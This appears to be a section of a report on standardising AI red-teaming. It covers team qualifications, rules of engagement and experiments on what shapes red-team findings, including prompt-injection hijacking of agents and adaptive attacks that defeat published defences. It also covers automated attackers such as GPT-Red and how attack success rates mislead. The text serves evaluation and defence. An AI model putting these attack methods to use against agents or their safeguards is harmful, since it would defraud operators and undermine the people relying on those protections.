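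Some of the marks should be for judgement. A candidate could read ten doubtful transcripts, decide which ones show a failure, and explain why. Examiners might disagree about the answers, but a red team's clients face the same disagreement, so it would be useful to know how a candidate handles it.

### Matching the team to the attacker

*AI Security Priorities* proposes instead that the skill required of a red team should depend on who is likely to attack. It classifies attackers by operational capacity (OC). OC3 covers persistent groups that don't work for a state, OC4 covers leading institutions with strong cyber capabilities, and OC5 covers states with very large resources. Companies can already buy red-teaming for OC3 and some of OC4, though it is often expensive. No commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker.

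The proposal is about protecting AI companies from sabotage and from the theft of their models and research. A team could satisfy it without asking a chatbot for anything harmful. Its members would need to understand conventional security, the servers that run a model, the controls on training data, and how an intruder might use a hijacked internal AI tool.

The proposed specifications still have to be written. For each level, they would set the team's size and depth of expertise, the length of the exercise and the budget, partly in person-years of elite work. They would also list the aggressive methods the team may use, such as running malicious code, deceiving employees or testing the locks. According to the proposal, vague guidance lets a company pay for too little and still claim compliance, but companies may reject rules that are too rigid. The proposal doesn't suggest a team size or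 a number of years for any level.

Few people can attack like a state, so an OC5 team would start with advantages that a state might obtain for itself, such as an insider's password, access to the network, entry to the building and full technical knowledge of the system. A bank's testers get such a leg-up only when they are stuck. The exercise would then test what happens after a break-in, which an ordinary team can investigate reasonably well, but its realism depends on whether the planners chose the right advantages. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that governments run red-teaming, because they have intelligence about what hostile states can do.

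The proposal is stricter than the bank rules on repairs. For example, a company might have two weeks to fix an urgent flaw and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, after which the team would test again. The bank rules set a deadline for the repair plan but let the bank propose dates for the work. The new specifications should also explain what to do about a weakness that the team noticed but couldn't exploit in the time it had, because a company would otherwise be tempted to treat the weakness as harmless.

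Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, and two of them are co-founders who own shares. They disclose that the recommendations could expand the company's market. RAND, where several other authors work, asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The conflict of interest is clearest in the idea of pre-approving elite red-teaming organisations, since Irregular would be a natural candidate. In the expert exercise behind the paper, red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance.

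### Rules of engagement from computer security

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of security red-teaming. The paper draws on an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack or a scan of the wider system, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Research papers are an imperfect guide to commercial work, since someone who publishes a new jailbreak has no reason to describe a client contract. But the review's findings are consistent with the complaint that AI red teams concentrate on the model and ignore the software around it.

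Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the written rules of engagement that security teams use. The organisation under test would define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it needs. It would also promise reasonable legal protection to people who test in good faith, and let them publish their findings after a grace period. In return, the red team would stay within the agreed limits and report flaws through an agreed process. Both sides would settle in advance who tells other companies that might have the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues mention a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting training data. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

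Legal protection can matter more than qualifications in deciding who tests. According to Sinha and colleagues, the usage policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. Even a skilled outside tester may stop if the provider could close her account or sue her.

Habits from computer security, such as the way flaws are repaired, don't always suit AI. A programmer can often fix a conventional flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. If the shoe shop had two weeks to repair its agent, it could block the exact wording of the gift message and close the case on time, but a slightly different message might work the next day. Sinha and colleagues recommend recording an unfixable weakness as a class and each attack as an instance of it, and putting several layers of defence around the model. The shop's report would then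 show one blocked message and one open weakness, and the €100 limit in the payment service would matter more than the message filter.

They also discuss the opposing view that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. They reply that attackers take the easiest route and don't care whether a weakness is in the model or the software. This argument is convincing for theft and fraud, but much weaker when there is no attacker, for instance when a chatbot gives worse advice to some ordinary users than to others.

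### Harms that security experience doesn't cover

Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends smaller loans to women than to men with the same income. A tester with ten years' experience of breaking into networks would easily meet the EU's requirements but might never think to compare the chatbot's answers to men and women, whereas a debt adviser who has never written code might try it in the first hour.

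Testing whether a model will give working instructions for growing a virus takes both skill at getting past its refusals and enough virology to judge the instructions, and one tester may not have both. Sinha and colleagues advise security teams to consult chemists or virologists about weapons, and psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harm. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material and offering them help afterwards. Under this advice, security specialists would lead the exercise and the other experts would assist, but it seems that medical experts should lead if the main worry is bad medical advice.

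A standard could require the team to name, for each risk in scope, someone who can provoke the behaviour and someone who can judge it. The same person could fill both roles. An assessor could check the names against the list of risks and ask for evidence of each person's knowledge. The Japanese guide already comes close to this by requiring an attack planner and experts on the system or its field.

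### Outsiders and a shortage of testers

Rules that require past work favour people with an established professional record. A student who has broken a dozen public chatbots in her spare time has no client references and couldn't count towards the three experienced people a bank needs, even though she might be the most useful person on the team. The EU's wording sets a minimum for the core of the team and seems to leave room for a fourth member without the required years of experience. A standard for AI could explicitly allow such members and accept results as evidence of skill, as Humane Intelligence did when it chose a red team from the highest scorers in a public contest.

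The shortage of experienced people is harder to solve. Someone who began red-teaming chatbots when ChatGPT appeared has just over four years' experience in December 2026. A standard that required a manager with five years of AI red-teaming experience would exclude nearly everyone who does the work. Counting years in ordinary computer security would make many more people eligible, but some of them would know little about language models.

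*AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that few people have the expertise to assess AI security and calls for training more. If a standard took effect before more were trained, a handful of approved firms would test most of the important systems, and anything they all tended to overlook would go unnoticed across those systems. Rotating the testers, which the paper suggests for security audits, would help only if there were enough firms to rotate.

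An AI standard could manage the shortage with an exception like the one in the bank rules. A developer could hire a less experienced team if it recorded which requirements the team didn't meet and how it compensated, such as by adding a specialist or extending the exercise. Most developers would probably need the exception for a while, but their reports would at least show customers which skills the team lacked.

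## Experiments on what determines a red team's findings

Two equally qualified red teams can attack the same chatbot and report very different results. One may have had more attempts, better tools, clearer instructions or a stricter definition of failure. To make their reports comparable, a standard has to fix these conditions or require the teams to disclose them. Experiments since 2024 show which conditions matter, although few researchers changed only one at a time.

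### Structured instructions and looser ones

In January 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tried giving red-teamers very specific instructions. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break a safety policy. A program generated the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values. The instructions specified which rule to attack, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also named a target group by race, gender or both. The red-teamer chose the topic.

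The researchers compared a sample of these conversations with samples from two earlier exercises that had looser instructions, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON, and sorted them into 20 clusters by subject. The most common subjects in STAR were gender stereotypes, racism and medicine, which were all in its instructions. Anthropic's red-teamers had concentrated on crime and explicit stories, and those at DEF CON on passwords and personal data.

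Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than structured ones. Their counts don't show that structured instructions produce broader coverage either. The three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR's template let the organisers decide where the effort went and spread it fairly evenly over the groups they had chosen. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the exercises also used different models and people. None of the three samples fully matched a fourth set, made up of real conversations that users had flagged, many about everyday advice or computer code.

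Random assignment also let the researchers check afterwards which combinations led to failures. They found that the chatbot treated some groups of non-white women worse than its separate results for race and gender would predict. A red-teamer working freely might have found an example of this but couldn't have shown that it was a pattern. However, the researchers warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise within a template, and suggest offering them the template as a starting point.

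### The wording of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions and kept the attacker the same. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker then wrote 100 prompts for each of the 45 versions and used them against five models. Another model scored the responses. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

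| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / by type / by one specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With / without worked examples | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With / without a definition of harm | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than the averages show. Attacks on GLM-5.2, which had strong safeguards, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but only 5.3% of the time when they named a specific danger, such as making a particular poison. For psychological harm, though, the most specific instructions worked best across the five models.

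The result for definitions is awkward for anyone drafting a standard, because a report is easier to interpret when everyone uses the same definition of harm. However, the comparison was between original sets that had a definition and ones that didn't, so another difference between the five sets may explain the result. An organisation could also avoid the problem by giving the definition to the people who judge the responses and the examples to the attackers.

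Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. If reports on two models cover different harms, a reader can easily mistake one effect for the other. The patterns held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger AI attacker, but human red-teamers may react differently to the same text.

### Who judges the answers

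Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether it matters who decides if an attack worked. When a conversation targeted a particular group, two annotators from that group usually rated it on a four-point scale, and some annotators from outside the group did the same for comparison. Group members thought the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders in the paper's table (30% in its text). The difference was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but could be due to chance for stereotypes.

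An organisation could therefore make a chatbot look safer just by replacing the annotators who judge its responses. Attackers from the target group did not succeed significantly more or less often than other attackers, so there is more reason for a standard to specify judges from that group than attackers from it.

The annotators often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about whether a short story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, and about whether to blame the chatbot when a red-teamer had tricked it. If two ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating, and the researchers kept all three. A standard could require this procedure.

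### People, programs and AI attackers

Dreadnode, which sells AI red-teaming, runs a public site where people try to extract secrets from language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. People who used a program for at least part of the work solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those working by hand.

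This result doesn't show that programs write better attacks. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. If every attempt had a 2% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed about 15% of the time and a session of 472 almost always, whoever wrote the attacks. Mulla and colleagues also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated, so sessions with many attempts were more likely to be counted as automated. Participants also chose their own methods. Those who could write an attack program may have been more skilled, and participants had little reason to write one for a challenge they could solve by hand in five minutes.

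Individual cases show the difference between programs and people more clearly. One program extracted a secret on its 614th attempt, with a request containing a misspelling. A person extracted another secret on the twelfth attempt by phrasing the request as a riddle. Few people would have continued after 613 failures, and a program that only varied the wording of a direct request might never have produced a riddle.

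In October 2025, people still did better than automated search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a selection of scenarios with defences in place. The search program succeeded in 69% of them, and human red-teamers collectively succeeded in all of them. But the human result combined the efforts of more than 500 contest participants, far more than most companies could hire.

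By July 2026, an AI attacker had outperformed human red-teamers on a similar task, reversing the previous ranking. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker, which OpenAI trained by having it compete against models that were learning to resist it. The researchers tested it on prompt-injection scenarios from an earlier public contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%.

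Part of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test attacks first, as GPT-Red could. Wallace and colleagues also gave another AI attacker a fixed number of queries. The attacker succeeded more often when it saw each response before writing the next attack than when it wrote all the attacks independently. This result supports the exploratory testers' way of working more directly than the text editor experiments did, because the attacker and the number of queries stayed the same.

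In a footnote, the researchers say that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In the contest scenarios, someone had already decided where the attack would go and what it should achieve. At the shoe shop, GPT-Red would probably write a better gift message than the tester did, but in a set-up like the contest's, someone would first have to tell it to attack through the gift message. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) proposes that AI do some activities alone, help people with others and leave the rest to them.

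A report that describes its testers only as "human red-teamers" is also too vague. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public contest with 464 participants and think a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. On Dreadnode's site, 41% of users never solved a challenge, while one user made 37,698 attempts. A company that recruits from the public could get either kind of user.

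### Known attacks and attacks made for the target

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how misleading a fixed list of known attacks can be as a test. A standard that required every developer to try the same 500 attacks, for example, would have this problem even though its results would be easy to reproduce.

The American agency and the UK AI Security Institute used prompt injection to try to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack from the existing collection succeeded 11% of the time. The red team then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model and tested them on others it had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three settings they weren't designed for, so they had not simply exploited a quirk of one set of tasks.

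Nasr and colleagues found the same thing with 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% against most of them. It rose from as little as 1% to more than 95% against two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, and from 2% to 96% against a third that trains the model on earlier attacks. Attacks on one system succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

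These figures show that someone with plenty of computing power can break the defences, but the researchers did not try to measure how hard this was. A defence that takes a day on expensive hardware to break may be good enough for the shoe shop, where a fraudster wants €80, but not for an agent that manages a pension fund.

Models have since become much harder to attack, but the choice of attacks still affects the result. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 resisted every stored attack that people had written for the contest, while new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for it in the same scenarios succeeded less than 4% of the time. Even that figure may understate how vulnerable the model is, since OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and an attacker with a different style might do better.

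A list of known attacks is still useful because it takes little effort to run and can catch a developer who has ignored familiar problems or reintroduced an old flaw. Regular updates, such as the monthly ones in the Chinese standard, help keep the list current, but the new entries are still not aimed at a particular system. CAISI reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models in the public contest often worked on weaker ones, while the reverse was less common. Attacks that succeed against the most robust models are therefore good additions to the list. A standard could require one result from the list and a separate one from attacks made for the system. It would have to fix the attacker's budget and access for the second result, but leave the choice of attacks open.

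The number of different attacks a team found is harder to compare. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a method for turning fixed attack templates into adaptive ones, defines coverage as the number of distinct ways the attacker can build a working attack. According to the paper, developers of leading systems judge variety by inspection or use unpublished sets of strategies. One team might count ten paraphrases as ten attacks and another as one. A shared classification would solve this, but it would need a category for attacks that fit nowhere else.

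### What an attack success rate measures

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes the lack of a standard definition of success in red-teaming. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, examines how this affects attack success rates, which it compares to survival rates in medicine. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. Similarly, two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same kind of quantity.

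Its main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one against the same model. With the new method, the researchers collected 392 responses to each harmful request and used a program to choose the most promising one. With the older method, they judged a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance of getting at least one harmful response among 392. The gap between 89% and 31% may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the attacks.

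The Microsoft researchers then tried repeating ordinary requests. They sent each of 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times, with the model set to give highly varied answers, and succeeded at least once for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised attack methods had reached 88% on that model. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the success that seems to come from sophisticated methods comes from repeated attempts.

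The unit of counting can have a similar effect. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and had 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% by attempts, 12.8% by submissions and 100% by models, since all 13 models failed at least once. The researchers report the rate by attempts, which ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its conclusion, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports 68 goals, 674 attacks, 7,727 trials and a success rate of about 85%. That could mean that roughly 58 goals were achieved, 573 attacks worked or 6,570 trials succeeded.

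Even when two teams count in the same way, the judge can distort the result. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful answer half the time, and an automatic judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the first chatbot's harmful answers but wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the reported rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second chatbot's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the reported rate is 46%. The first chatbot looks much worse even though the two are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

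The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a test in which a judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. A judge's errors matter most when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, a model that never fails will appear to fail 1% of the time, twice the lowest rate in the contest.

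A high success rate is weak evidence about safety when most of the requests are borderline or harmless. The Microsoft researchers looked at ten requests that another study had used to test a ban on political activities. They thought answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case, and they considered seven borderline and two harmless.

The argument applies only to red teams that want to measure something. If the shoe shop just wants to know whether its agent can be tricked into paying a refund, one confirmed example is enough.

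### From one attempt to many

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. A report could honestly give 2%, 18% or 87% for the same system, depending on how many attempts it counts.

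Readers can't always convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for repeated attempts. Suppose a team tries each of 100 attack goals once, with an average success rate of 2%. If every goal has a 2% chance per attempt, the team can expect to achieve about 87 of them by trying each 100 times. But if two goals always work and the other 98 never do, it will still achieve only two. CAISI's results fell between these extremes. Its attacks on five kinds of task succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt, and 80% with 25. If every case had a 57% chance on each attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in every case, so some cases must have been far more resistant than others.

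The same reasoning applies when no attempt succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A team that makes 300 random attempts without success can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and drawn at random from a defined pool of attacks, and that the judge doesn't miss any successes. Even then, if the rate were just under 1%, someone who made 500 attempts from the same pool would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

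The limit of 1% doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts, because such an attacker writes the 301st attempt after seeing how the first 300 failed, rather than drawing it from the same pool. Its chance of success can't be calculated from those 300 failures. Extrapolating from them can be very wrong, as it was for the defences that blocked 99% of known attacks and then failed against more than 95% of adapted ones.

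When a skilled team fails to break a system, its report can still describe the effort. "Three experienced testers spent two weeks on the refund agent and didn't get a refund" is useful evidence, especially if the same team has broken similar agents. But readers can't turn it into a probability unless they know how often such a team misses an existing flaw.

### What a comparable report must state

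Suppose the shoe shop receives reports on two rival agents, one with an attack success rate of 3% and the other with 30%. Before it chooses the first agent, it has to rule out reasons for the gap other than better security. The team that tested the second agent may have counted a success if any of 100 tries worked. It may have used a trained AI attacker or had a chance to rehearse on the agent. Its judge may have flagged harmless answers as successful attacks, or it may have tested an older version of the agent. A report therefore has to state each of these details.

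| Minimum content | What the shop would want to read |
|---|---|
| Attempts: goals, tries per goal, stopping rule and unit of the success rate | "Five goals and 300 attempts, each informed by the last; two goals achieved; nine attempts succeeded" |
| Attacker resources: people, skills, time, tools, computing power and instructions | "Two testers for four days, one with experience of shop returns; one free scanner; instructions attached" |
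| Access: what the attacker could see, change and rehearse on | "Chat, order fields and logs of the agent's actions; no access to its instructions" |
| Judging rule: the criteria, who or what applied them, and known errors | "Any refund against written policy; payment log checked by program; two people read doubtful cases" |
| System version: model, instructions, settings, defences and date | "Supplier's March model, shop's twelfth set of instructions, €100 limit switched on" |

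Settings belong in the last row because they can change the result even when the model's name stays the same. In the public contest, for example, the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. Instructions that explain how to cause serious harm may be too dangerous to publish in full. Feffer and colleagues suggest describing their main features instead, such as their length, the harms they name and whether they include examples.

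Stating all this makes differences visible but doesn't remove them. To compare two agents fairly, the shop would need to use the same attackers, budget, access and judging rule for both. It would also need to account for testing order, because a team that attacks one agent first learns things it can use on the other. The contest organisers hid the models' names and listed them in a different random order for each participant. A small team could imitate the random order by having half its members start with each agent. To compare two red teams, the shop would give both the same version of one agent.

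The most useful addition to these five items is a record of every attempt, including failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that problems with success rates are often impossible to correct later unless the original team kept very detailed data. With a full record, the shop could recalculate a rate by goals or by attempts, or have a second person judge the same answers. For 300 attempts, that would take a few hours.
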